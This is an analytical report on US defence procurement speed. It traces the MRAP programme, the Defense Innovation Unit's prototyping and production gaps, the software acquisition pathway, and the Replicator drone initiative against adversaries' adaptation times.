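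Armour protects against a bomb however it is set off. The Humvee, the standard American military vehicle at the time, had a flat underside that took the full force of a blast from below. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are heavy trucks with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast sideways. Thomas Miller, a former manager of the MRAP programme, recalled in Defense AT&L that the Marine Corps had already bought some for bomb-disposal teams and engineers between 2004 and 2006.

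| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders state an urgent need, initially for 1,169 vehicles | 0 |
| November 2006 | First contract, followed by orders for 144 vehicles | 21 |
| February 2007 | First deliveries under that contract | 24 |
| May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top priority | 27 |
| October 2007 | Initial operational capability | About 33 |
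| May 2008 | 9,121 vehicles delivered | 39 |
| July 2009 | 16,204 vehicles produced | 53 |

Almost two-thirds of the 33 months passed before anyone signed a contract. The Marine Corps first responded to the request by choosing Humvees with extra armour, and commanders spent the next 18 months asking for something stronger. If the Marine Corps had ordered MRAPs immediately, and the later steps had taken as long as they did, fielding time (D) would have been about a year. The 33 months understates D, because the bombs were killing people before the commanders wrote their request.

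Once the Pentagon had decided to buy, it moved quickly. It set only minimal requirements, insisted on proven technology, and gave contracts to nine companies, buying four vehicles from each for testing. One company missed the deadline and another's vehicles failed to meet the minimum standard, so the Marine Corps dropped both. Larger orders went to the companies that could build good vehicles fastest. Government workers installed the radios and other equipment, and some manufacturers bought steel with their own money before they had an order. Miller reported that production capacity rose from 82 vehicles a month in June 2007 to 1,300 in December.

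The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began, much as the Army later did with IVAS. But MRAPs used existing technology, and from March 2007 the Pentagon tested how well they withstood explosions. Later tests found that the trucks were too big for many city streets and performed poorly off-road, and that having several designs complicated repairs. These faults were tolerable for soldiers who needed protection on a road.

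The bill had reached $22.7 billion by 2009. The Pentagon eventually ordered almost 28,000 of the trucks, according to World Politics Review's *U.S. Drawdown in Iraq, Afghanistan Presents Long-Term Logistical Challenges*. Estimates of the final cost range from $40 billion in Inside Defense's *Military pushes back as vehicle effort called a 'boondoggle'* (2012) to $45 billion in Tadjdeh's *The MRAP*.

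### Whether the trucks saved lives

Casualties were about 75% lower among service members riding in MRAPs than among those in Humvees, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter. This doesn't mean that total American casualties fell by 75%, and the figure is unrelated to Sullivan's 75%, which is the share of casualties that bombs caused. The comparison could overstate the MRAP's benefit, since most MRAPs reached Iraq around the time that fatal attacks there were becoming less frequent.

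The Pentagon office that ran the programme went much further, crediting MRAPs with saving 40,000 lives, Tadjdeh reported. That is very hard to believe, because fewer than 7,000 American service members died in the two wars, and the death toll without MRAPs would have had to be about seven times as high.

*The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, 2013) used restricted military data to examine whether whole units had fewer deaths after the Army gave them better-protected vehicles. It studied the change from light vehicles to medium ones, such as armoured Humvees, and then from medium ones to heavy ones, such as MRAPs. In infantry units, medium vehicles reduced deaths at a cost of between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. The economists' preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the level they considered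 good value. Medium vehicles made no difference to deaths in administrative and support units. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones generally "did not appreciably reduce fatalities".

Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* covers an essay in which economists wrote that an MRAP cost about $600,000, roughly three times as much as a medium vehicle. They recommended giving MRAPs only to the few units in the heaviest fighting.

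Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had campaigned for MRAPs, objected that the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan had judged a programme serving all four services on a narrow set of data (Breaking Defense, 2012). He also thought they should have looked at deaths per attack. They replied that this measure leaves out the vehicles' effect on when, where and how attacks happen.

Both sides could be right about what they measured. Suppose a unit replaces its Humvees with MRAPs and deaths per bomb fall by 75%. If insurgents respond by planting four times as many bombs, or by attacking soldiers on foot, the unit may lose as many people as before. A soldier who drives over a bomb is still safer in an MRAP, but a commander deciding how to spend $45 billion should care more about the unit's total losses, for which Rohlfs and Sullivan have the more relevant measure. But their data cover Army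 units, so they can't show what MRAPs did for the Marines who first asked for them.

### Why the programme was hard to repeat

The programme's former manager for the Marine Corps, whom Hicks and Sherman quote, credited its success to steady support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget". He said most programmes could not have both, and he didn't see this one as a model for ordinary purchases.

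GAO's Sullivan came to a similar conclusion. Most of the money came from supplemental appropriations, the extra war funding Congress provided outside the regular budget process. Gates also gave the programme a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest industrial priority, which put its contracts ahead of others for steel and other materials. The rating works only for a few programmes at a time, because every other order has to wait longer. Sullivan thought other programmes could copy the minimal requirements, proven technology, competition between manufacturers and the government's role in fitting the final equipment.

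Hicks and Sherman add that MRAPs were ready-made. The Pentagon had to choose them, pay for them and find factories to build them, but it didn't have to invent them. Money and priority would help less against a threat that no existing product can counter.

Gates's personal attention may be the hardest part to reproduce. He set up a task force partly to get around the Pentagon's usual bureaucracy, according to Miller. But he did so in May 2007, more than two years after the Marines' request. A process that depends on the defense secretary noticing problems will be slow to address the ones he hasn't noticed.

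### The shrinking gaps between fatal attacks

While the Pentagon was buying armour, insurgents were killing troops more and more often. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) proposed a simple formula for this acceleration in the journal *Science*. They adapted it from studies of factories and surgical teams, which tend to get faster at a task as they repeat it:

interval n = first interval × n^(−b)

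The first interval is the number of days between the first two fatal attacks in a province. The exponent b measures how quickly the later intervals shrink. If b is zero, the attacks keep a steady pace, and if it is negative, they become less frequent.

The team explained its method in an earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011). Its main source was iCasualties, a public website that recorded coalition deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The researchers counted the days on which hostile action killed at least one member of the coalition forces in a province. In Afghanistan, they found that provinces with a longer first interval then sped up faster:

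b = 0.91 × log10(first interval) − 1.25

For a first interval of 100 days, b is 0.57, and the formula predicts a second interval of 67 days, a third of 53 and a tenth of about 27. A planner could in principle forecast years of attacks from just the first two, but the forecasts were rough, and the team claimed only that the worst of them had the right order of magnitude. Brian Tivnan, a co-author, said in the University of Vermont's *When Blue King Fights Red Queen* that the method might not give the date of the eleventh fatal attack, but could show the general path of the second to the fiftieth.

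To explain the curve, the researchers modeled a race between the military, which they called the Blue King, and the insurgents, whom they called the Red Queen after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. After each fatal day, a coin toss raises or lowers the insurgents' lead by one step. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start is the square root of n. If fatal attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them are divided by the square root of n, which makes b equal to 0.5. If the military never adapts, the lead grows by a full step each time and b is 1, while b stays near zero if the military cancels every gain at once. The provinces' values of b were spread around 0.5.

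This is weaker support for the model than it may seem. The square root describes the average of many races, while the lead in any one province would wander up and down. A spread of values around 0.5 would also fit many other explanations. The researchers thought the link between b and the first interval might come from insurgents copying successful tactics from other provinces. But that equation also means all the fitted curves pass through roughly the same point, an interval of about 24 days around the twelfth or thirteenth fatal day. If provinces end up about equally violent, those that started quieter must show a steeper change, whether or not insurgents copied tactics from other provinces.

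The data are also a small and unusual sample. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the *Science* paper used 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, about 2% of the at least 21,000 bombs the military had recorded there. In Iraq the share was about 1.4%. The *Science* paper also left out attacks on civilians and local security forces, and tested rival explanations only briefly. It excluded non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day, so the interval between them would always have been one day. Its formula therefore describes deaths, not how often insurgents attacked or changed their methods.

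Deaths can become more frequent for many reasons, such as more patrols, more insurgents or more explosives. Johnson and colleagues partly addressed the first explanation by noting that, in Iraq, the intervals between deaths began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops. More targets therefore don't automatically bring more frequent deaths. Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, dismissed the recent critiques of this research as fundamentally flawed, though he agreed that nobody can know exactly who did what, and why, in a conflict.

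*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) later applied the formula to drone strikes, in which the stronger side does the attacking, and found that their timing also followed a power law. It linked a slowdown in escalation to the closure of a main drone base in 2011, so bases and money may shape such a curve as much as learning does. Calculating R or D for the roadside-bomb war would require the dates when each new type of bomb and each countermeasure came into use, which a list of deaths doesn't contain.

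## Faster buying through the Defense Innovation Unit and the software pathway

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office with roots in Silicon Valley, looks for useful products that already exist, as the MRAPs did. It usually takes about six months to sign a contract to adapt one for military use, but only about half of its completed projects reach production, some years later. Since 2020, the Pentagon has also had a separate fast route for software, the software acquisition pathway, which lets a programme deliver software in repeated small releases. Very few of the most expensive weapon programmes use it.

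### DIU's place in the Pentagon

The defense secretary created DIU in April 2015, with headquarters in Mountain View, California, because much of the technology the Pentagon wanted was coming from commercial companies. At first its staff mainly built contacts between the Pentagon and these companies. In 2016 DIU began testing commercial products on military problems, using a contracting method it had designed, according to GAO's 2025 audit, *Defense Innovation Unit*.

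In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made DIU's director report to him instead of the under secretary for research, and appointed Doug Beck to the job, as Hicks and Sherman recount. Congress made this reporting line law that December. Beck's office concluded that DIU had proved commercial products could work but had not got them to enough troops. Its new plan, DIU 3.0, focused on the military's most serious problems and on getting products into full production. DIU also helped run the Replicator drone initiative.

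Beck resigned in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the paperwork to make DIU a field activity, a standing organisation that serves the whole Pentagon. He wrote in a memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), that DIU had succeeded because it was small, fast and focused, and that the new status would preserve those qualities.

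It is less clear who directs DIU day to day. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael (2026), told a House subcommittee in May that Hegseth had realigned DIU under Michael's leadership. At the same hearing, DIU's new director, Owen West (2026), pointed out that he was also a principal staff assistant, who by law reports to the secretary.

West cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which link many sensors and weapons. Cyber and space each had a portfolio when GAO did its audit, so DIU may now give less attention to new threats in either field. In October 2026 West took leave to run a new office for unmanned systems. His deputy, Travis Metz, who had led the Drone Dominance Program, became acting director and reports directly to Hegseth, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026).

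### How DIU buys a prototype

One of DIU's biggest successes is a small underwater drone that finds and identifies objects on the sea floor. The Navy wanted it to replace an older model. Under the standard process, the Navy would have started by setting a fixed requirement. A DIU project starts with a problem instead, and DIU and its military partner choose an approach after seeing what companies can offer.

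| Step | What happens | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | DIU and the partner agree on the need and check that a commercial market exists | None given |
| Invite ideas | Companies answer a published problem statement | About 10 days |
| Choose and negotiate | Selected companies pitch, then submit full proposals | 60–90 days |
| Build the prototype | Companies adapt their products and the partner tries them | 12–24 months |
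| Move to production | A service or command buys the product for regular use | None given |

A company's first response is typically no more than five pages or 15 slides. A small firm can prepare that in days, which makes it easy to compete. DIU received 132 proposals for a project to connect government and commercial satellite networks. It could afford eight agreements at first and added a ninth later.

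DIU signs its prototype contracts as "other transaction" agreements, which are generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the oversight that goes with them. For example, a company doesn't need a special accounting system for government work. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without holding another competition, provided companies competed for the prototype contract.

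DIU aims to sign a prototype agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. From fiscal 2016 to 2023, 85% of its awards missed the 90-day mark, averaging about 172 days. DIU's annual reports suggest it was getting slower, with the average rising from 137 days in fiscal 2021 (Edwards, 2022) to 197 days in fiscal 2023 (Edwards, 2024). The number of proposals rose from 1,116 to 1,768 over the same period, so a heavier workload may explain part of the slowdown. DIU kept the target, but its officials told GAO they regarded it as an ideal they could not achieve soon.

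Even 197 days is short compared with the 26 months an ordinary idea can wait for funding. But the work begins only after the contract is signed. If the award takes 172 days and the prototype takes a year, the fielding time (D) is at least 537 days. Against an adversary with a workaround time (R) of 60 days, the protected share is 10%. Signing the contract in 60 days would raise it to only 12%, because building and testing take most of the time.

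Troops can sometimes use the prototype itself. DIU's Harmonious Rook project used commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation. In November 2024, officials said three of its four prototypes were already supplying data for operations. In such a case, D ends well before any production contract. This is easier with data or software than with drones, because many users can share one working version, whereas each unit needs its own drone.

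### The valley of death

The makers of the underwater drone finished two competing prototypes in 2019. The Navy did not award a production contract for one of them until 2023, and the other still had none. Defense News (2024) reported that the contract was worth up to $350 million, the largest to come out of DIU's work at that point.

People in the defence industry call the gap between a working prototype and a production contract the "valley of death", because a small company with investors to repay may run out of money if it has to wait four years for an order.

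The budget calendar creates much of the gap. A service that waits to see the prototype work before requesting production money has to wait for another budget cycle. If it asks earlier, Congress has to decide whether to pay for something unproven. DIU officials told GAO that some prototypes work but the office that would buy them can't secure long-term funding.

Hicks and Sherman describe several "valleys of death", including the gaps between basic research and advanced development and between an approved programme and large-scale production. They add that these gaps can be useful if they filter out weaker ideas. In a Pentagon programme of joint experiments, nine of the first 23 projects proved technically mature enough to pass to the services, and many of the other 14 presumably stopped for good reason.

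DIU's success rate has the same ambiguity. Through fiscal 2023 it had awarded 450 prototype agreements, of which 62 led to production. DIU reports a success rate of 51% because it counts only projects in which at least one prototype was complete. Counting all 450 agreements gives about 14%, which understates its success because some were still running and others were rivals within a single project. Neither percentage separates prototypes that failed from those that worked but found no buyer. Reformers need to know how many worked but found no buyer, because more production money would help only the companies that made those prototypes.

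DIU considers a rate of about 50% a reasonable level of risk. It has also tried to identify buyers earlier. Before DIU began a 2021 project on cyber threats, US Cyber Command was prepared to pay for both the prototypes and the work that followed. Three of the four prototypes went on to production. GAO examined six projects and found that early paperwork for five of them included a possible route to production, though it had picked mostly larger projects.

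Attention from senior officials helps too, as it did with MRAPs. In 2022 the Pentagon set up a small team to remove obstacles for selected programmes that were close to delivery. Hicks and Sherman credit it with bringing equipment into use two to four years sooner on average. Hicks backed the team as deputy secretary, so she is partly assessing her own work.

Many large programmes don't use innovation offices to find new technology. In 2026, GAO found that 25 of 45 costly programmes that depend on critical technologies reported no work with any innovation organisation, a category that also includes universities and national laboratories. More than 100 innovation organisations operate inside the Pentagon. Mike Brown, a former DIU director, said the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom" and the result was confusing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements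 AI, Innovation Reforms*.

### DIU's flexible money

For most of its history, DIU relied on its military partners' budgets. They supplied more than 90% of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to its prototypes through fiscal 2023. DIU sometimes covered a shortfall, as when one of the partners in Harmonious Rook had no money immediately available for an urgent need and DIU paid so that work could start.

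Congress then raised research and development funding for DIU and its affiliated offices from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024. About $589 million of this was a new fund for getting products into use. DIU can spend it on development, testing, procurement and changes to production, which would normally require several colours of money. A service could use the fund to order a first batch while its own request goes through the budget process.

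The fund is too small to replace that process. At full value, it would cover fewer than two contracts the size of the underwater drone's. It also leaves a service that accepts a first batch to find money for spare parts, training and the next order.

In August 2026 DIU turned to a different obstacle, the lack of approved workspace that often keeps companies from doing classified work. Its Bridge Program will try faster ways to design, build and approve that workspace, starting with sites that companies can share (Edwards, 2026, *Defense Innovation Unit Unveils Bridge Program*). One will be in Pittsburgh. The programme is too new to have shortened anyone's wait by much.

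### What DIU measures

GAO's audit found that DIU couldn't tell how well it was doing. Before 2023 it had five performance goals, but only two had both a target and a deadline: signing an agreement in 60 to 90 days and finishing a prototype in 12 to 24 months. DIU also counted the products that reached production but didn't consistently set a target for that number.

DIU planned to set new measures for DIU 3.0 by February 2024, but it still had none in September. GAO made six recommendations, mostly about setting targets, collecting the right data and using the results. DIU agreed with them and told GAO in May 2025 that a working group would write targets for its 2026 assessment. GAO still lists all six as open.

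William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown in its earlier years that it could quickly prototype and deliver commercial technology, and now needed a way to judge its progress at larger scale. His assessment is consistent with the missed 90-day target because DIU was still fast by Pentagon standards.

The number of products reaching production is a poor measure of D. DIU counts a project as a success when a partner signs a production contract, which may happen months or years before troops receive anything. The dates when the partner first described the problem and when enough units had a working solution would be more informative. DIU could publish both for each project without waiting for Congress or the services.

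### Competition, oversight and size

Critics object that the method gives a company a valuable production contract without a second competition. DIU can reply that the first competition is unusually open, with an average of 54 proposals for each problem it published in fiscal 2023. But those companies competed on a short pitch to build a prototype, and the winner may be the only one with a tested product when the Pentagon later negotiates the price of thousands of units.

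Skipping the second competition makes sense for an urgent countermeasure. At DIU's usual pace, a new round would take 172 days, nearly three times as long as a countermeasure with an R of 60 days would stay useful. The argument is much weaker for the underwater drone, because the Navy took four years to buy it and DIU could have run several more competitions in that time. The Navy did at least have two finished prototypes to choose between.

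The exemption from procurement rules involves a similar tradeoff. Those rules help auditors check what a company spent, but they discourage companies with plenty of civilian customers from working with the Pentagon. A prototype costing a few million dollars puts little public money at risk. The Pentagon has more reason to want spending records for a production contract worth several hundred million, and a company with an order that size can better afford to keep them.

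DIU's purchases are also small by Pentagon standards. The production contracts from its prototypes through fiscal 2023 had a combined ceiling of just over $5.5 billion, less than 1% of the Pentagon's base budget for 2026 alone, and actual spending may be lower. Eight projects reached production in fiscal 2021, 17 in fiscal 2022 (C4ISRNet, 2023), and ten in fiscal 2023. DIU argued that the drop did not mean less impact, citing the size of the underwater drone contract.

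A small purchase can still be worthwhile if it arrives when troops need it. In fiscal 2021 DIU helped Anduril, a defence start-up, win a contract worth up to $99.9 million for equipment to protect bases from drones. Buyers committed $35 million within 90 days of the award, according to figures Acquisition Talk (2022) compiled from DIU's annual report. This shows that a production contract can be used quickly when several customers have money ready.

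### The rules of the software pathway

The Pentagon used to buy software much as it bought ships, although software should be easier to supply than a drone because a second copy costs almost nothing. In 2020 it introduced the software acquisition pathway as one of several routes for different kinds of programme, alongside the middle tier and the standard route.

A programme on the software pathway starts with a short statement of needs and an agreement with the people who will use the software. The team builds an early version, gets users' reactions and works towards a minimum viable capability release, the first version good enough for real operations. Under the Pentagon's October 2020 rules, the programme must show that the software is ready for operational use within a year of first committing money to develop it. After that, it must deliver new capability at least once a year, and the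 rules encourage more frequent delivery.

In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to make the software pathway the preferred route for all software in weapon systems. He wrote that the Pentagon had struggled to move away from a process designed around hardware.

Only three of the programmes in GAO's July 2026 assessment used the software pathway, up from none the year before. The Army's XM30 fighting vehicle uses it for extra features, while the vehicle's built-in software stays on the middle tier. The other two, a ground system for missile-warning satellites and a new generation of military GPS receivers, moved to the software pathway after their five years on the middle tier ran out. They may have moved mainly because of that time limit rather than Hegseth's order.

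The three programmes are only part of the total, because GAO's assessment covers only very expensive weapon programmes. In February 2022 the Pentagon was already tracking 35 programmes on the software pathway, including business systems and cybersecurity tools, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

Another 48 programmes in GAO's assessment use modern software methods but follow other acquisition pathways. Most of these methods involve Agile development, in which a team builds and tests a small working piece in each short cycle. GAO warns that these programmes must still follow requirements processes that generally don't fit Agile. A team may finish a useful feature in three weeks and then have to wait for officials to change a requirements document written years before.

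Frequent releases do not suit all software. Officials replacing the B-52 bomber's engines told GAO they were not developing the system in steps because every flight-critical part has to work fully from the start. Bill Greenwalt, a former congressional staff member who wrote many of the acquisition reform laws and strongly supports Agile, conceded to Breaking Defense (2020) that it would not suit everything, including the first software to fly a plane. But he thought the Pentagon as a whole was using none of the best practices companies had already worked out.

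### How often new software arrives

The available figures on software delivery are old and not encouraging. Industry advises Agile teams to deliver as often as every two weeks. GAO found that in June 2021 only six of the 36 weapon programmes that reported using Agile were delivering software to users in under three months. In its next annual assessment, GAO found that most of the large programmes it reviewed delivered much less often than advised, "sometimes a year or more", according to FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems in a timely manner*.

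Programmes may have improved since then. GAO's 2026 chapter on software focuses on methods and tools. More programmes now follow several of the practices GAO looks for, though fewer than half use a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together daily. These findings don't show how often troops receive a new version. In 2021 GAO also found that the Pentagon had no strategy for collecting data on the software pathway, and it later found that DIU similarly lacked measures of its own success.

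Releasing software only once a year, the minimum, would be far too slow against an adversary that changes its methods every 60 days. If a new threat appears at a random point between two releases and programmers finish a fix in time for the next one, the average delay is half the interval, or six months with yearly releases.

| Time between releases | Average wait | Highest protected share if R is 60 days |
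|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7 days | 90% |
| Three months | 45 days | 57% |
| One year | 183 days | 25% |

These are upper limits, because writing the fix, testing it and getting security approval all take time. A programme can send out an urgent fix between scheduled releases, but a team could follow the Pentagon's rule exactly and still leave its users unprotected three-quarters of the time.

Frequent releases help only when software can solve the problem. New code might let a jammer cover another frequency if its antenna and amplifier support it, but it won't let the jammer stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

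## The Replicator initiative, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to supply American forces with thousands of inexpensive drones by August 2025, using existing laws and budget procedures. It chose the first models less than four months later and delivered some of them about five months after that. But the only public figure for deliveries from around the August 2025 deadline is "hundreds".

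Replicator is a good test of how fast the existing system can move under pressure from senior leaders. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ran it with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Together they could settle most Pentagon disputes over requirements, policy and money. But unlike the MRAP programme, Replicator had no extra war funding.

### The aim and the deadline

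Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, in a speech at an industry conference. She wanted "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems are cheap enough that losing them in use is acceptable. The drones were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. They might also make an opponent waste expensive interceptors on cheap targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains.

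Hicks also wanted to show that the Pentagon could buy equipment quickly, and then to repeat the process with another kind. Her speechwriter took the name "Replicator" from the machines in *Star Trek* that make copies of objects.

She kept the plan within a small circle until the speech because she had seen officials water down other leaders' ideas. The service secretaries' offices received the full text only the evening before. This protected the plan, but it left the services unprepared to train people on the drones or maintain them. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025) found that the lack of earlier coordination delayed that work in *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard student study based on 29 interviews. One of the three had spent a summer working at DIU, which coordinated Replicator.

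### Choosing drones in four months

Hicks and Grady led a steering group that met every quarter, starting in late September 2023. DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a monthly working group below it, and DIU staff dealt with problems between meetings. The services kept control of their own purchases, as Senate appropriators preferred.

Normally a military command states a need, the Joint Staff confirms it, and a service confirms it again, with memos passing between the offices. The Pentagon then looks for equipment that meets the need. Hicks and Sherman say this process usually takes one to two years. For Replicator, the offices agreed on the need together on a secure call. Other staff meanwhile checked how many drones the factories could build, which existing contracts the Pentagon could use and where the money might come from. Three six-week reviews, for example, take 18 weeks in sequence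 but only six in parallel.

| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator | 0 |
| September 2023 | Steering group first meets | 1 |
| December 2023 | Hicks approves the first group of systems | Just under 4 |
| March 2024 | Congress votes money for Replicator | 7 |
| May 2024 | Hicks confirms the first deliveries | 9 |
| Summer 2024 | Hicks approves a second group | About 11 |
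| June 2025 | DIU's Replicator director leaves, with "hundreds" delivered | 22 |
| August 2025 | Deadline | 24 |

Selection therefore took about a third of the shortest usual time. The comparison slightly overstates the gain in speed, because the services nominated equipment they already knew. Many of the drones belonged to programmes that had funding but little support from services more interested in ships, fighter jets and long-range missiles, so, like the MRAPs, they needed someone senior to choose them.

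This also helps explain why the first deliveries came only two months after the funding. The full list of systems is secret, but those the Pentagon has named include the Switchblade 600, a drone that can circle over an area before diving onto a target, and several small scouting drones. By August 2024, the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024).

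### Finding the money

Hicks announced Replicator a month before fiscal 2024 began, too late to include it in that year's budget request. Her team planned to find about $500 million for the first year in existing or already proposed budgets, and to request another $500 million for fiscal 2025. Senate appropriators had recently objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programmes between budgets, so the team had to use existing procedures.

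Congress then passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late. In February 2024 the Pentagon asked to reprogramme $300 million of previously appropriated money, far too much to move without Congress's approval. It proposed taking the money from less important accounts that were underspent, partly to reassure lawmakers who feared Replicator would take funds from long-range missiles.

Senate appropriators found a quicker way to fund Replicator, cancelling the money in the accounts the Pentagon had offered and appropriating it again for Replicator in the fiscal 2024 appropriation, which passed in March 2024. Replicator had its own money seven months after the announcement, compared with as long as 26 months for an ordinary idea. But Haley and colleagues found that getting the money took more of DIU's time than planned, and that appropriators kept asking for detailed updates afterwards.

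It isn't clear how much money this was. The statement accompanying the law mentioned "more than $200,000,000". According to Albon (2024), in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*, that was far less than Hicks had predicted earlier that month. Hicks and Sherman write that the real total was higher, and that the Pentagon and Congress agreed to publish only an approximate sum so that nobody could work out which drones the money would buy. The Congressional Research Service lists the $300 million request and the $200 million appropriation as separate sources of money, but in Hicks and Sherman's account the appropriation replaced the request, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

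The Pentagon first publicly disclosed Replicator's planned two-year cost, $1 billion, in March 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). Hicks had earlier described the cost as about 0.5% of the defence budget, but $500 million a year is closer to 0.06%.

The second year's money came even later. Congress never passed a normal budget for fiscal 2025, and Hicks and Sherman say a $500 million item in the July 2025 reconciliation law provided the missing money. The president signed that law 55 days before Replicator's deadline. If the initiative had no other money for its second year, half of its budget arrived after more than 90% of its schedule had passed.

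### Hundreds instead of thousands

The best available count comes from T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU. At a Brookings Institution event in 2025, he said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" between late 2023 and his departure early that summer. He added that thousands more were on contract and still in production, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

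Later reports of "hundreds" add little new evidence. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure to a former official and cites the same event. Haley and colleagues understood the DIU figure to cover only the Switchblade. If so, the total could be higher. More drones may also have arrived between Allen's departure in June and the deadline in August. Still, the Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop a newer figure, and it would have had some reason to announce meeting such a public goal.

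If the Pentagon delivered 900 drones between May 2024 and June 2025, it averaged about 70 a month, while Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month, according to estimates quoted by the Congressional Research Service. But the two kinds of drone are very different. A Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000 and some Ukrainian attack drones as little as $300, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. A $300 drone built for a front line a few miles away would be little use across the distances of the western Pacific.

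The Switchblade's price also limited how many drones Replicator could buy. $1 billion buys 10,000 drones at $100,000 each, and Replicator had to pay for boats and software too. It could afford "multiple thousands" of drones, but not the numbers that Ukraine uses.

Replicator therefore did better on latency than on output. Some troops had their first drones nine months after the announcement. But fielding time (D) runs until enough units have the equipment, and by the Pentagon's own measure, Replicator had still not reached that point after 22 months.

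### Where the time went

The Pentagon may have later lost some of the time it saved in choosing the drones. The Wall Street Journal found, according to a summary in Responsible Statecraft, that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or slow to build in large numbers. A few were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon picked them. Hicks had said that Replicator scaled up the most viable work already under way, but she and Sherman acknowledge in a footnote that some nominated systems needed further hardware or software development.

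The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of different drones at once. The second group of systems, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, emphasized this software more, but the problem continued. In a test off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault caused two drone boats to collide, and DIU paused a nearly $20 million contract with the software supplier L3Harris.

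Testing also strained the schedule, because the Pentagon had built most of its test ranges for crewed aircraft and vehicles and had too few suitable places to test drones. The services resisted most strongly when they learned they would have to pay for much of Replicator from other programmes. Hicks required whoever nominated a drone for the second group to find the money for it, though DIU ended up funding most of the initial work.

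Haley and colleagues describe another problem that could matter even more in a long war. Security rules and limited bandwidth prevented the services from updating the drones' software remotely, so company technicians had to do it on site. If an adversary changes its jamming every 60 days, technicians would have to visit every unit that often to keep up. DIU tried to buy software separately from hardware so that more companies could write updates. But if a drone fails when its hardware and software come from different companies, each company has a reason to blame the other.

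Senior leaders could make officials decide faster, and Congress found a way to move the money, but they had less control over how fast factories could build the drones and how soon the software would work.

### The counter-drone phase

In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose defence against small drones as the focus of the next phase, Replicator 2, because he wanted to protect the most important military bases and concentrations of troops. Austin had commanded troops in Iraq, and Hicks and Sherman compare the drone threat to the roadside bombs that killed many troops there.

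Replicator 2 went back to the ordinary budget calendar. Albon (2024) reported in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* that the Pentagon planned to request money for it in the fiscal 2026 budget. Its 24 months would begin only when Congress provided that money, whereas Hicks had counted the first phase's from the day of her speech. Fiscal 2026 started in October 2025, so even if Congress had passed the budget on time, the deadline would have been October 2027, three years after Austin's order.

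In August 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the Pentagon's counter-drone work and gave it Replicator 2's resources. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's order. A fielding time of 15 months gives a protected share of about 12% against an adversary with a workaround time (R) of 60 days. The real figure would be lower, because delivery comes after purchase and the drones had been a threat for some time before Austin acted.

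### New owners and a much larger budget request

In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio, including the first-phase drones, from DIU to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Wall Street Journal had reported that delays were one reason for the move. Opening a March 2026 hearing, Senator Roger Wicker said DAWG would lead work on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

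Hegseth reorganised the work again in June 2026, placing DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single manager for unmanned systems. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he conceded that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The manager reports to the deputy secretary, can order changes to the services' drone budgets and decides when a drone is ready for mass production. These powers go well beyond DIU's coordinating role and no longer depend on a deputy secretary's personal interest.

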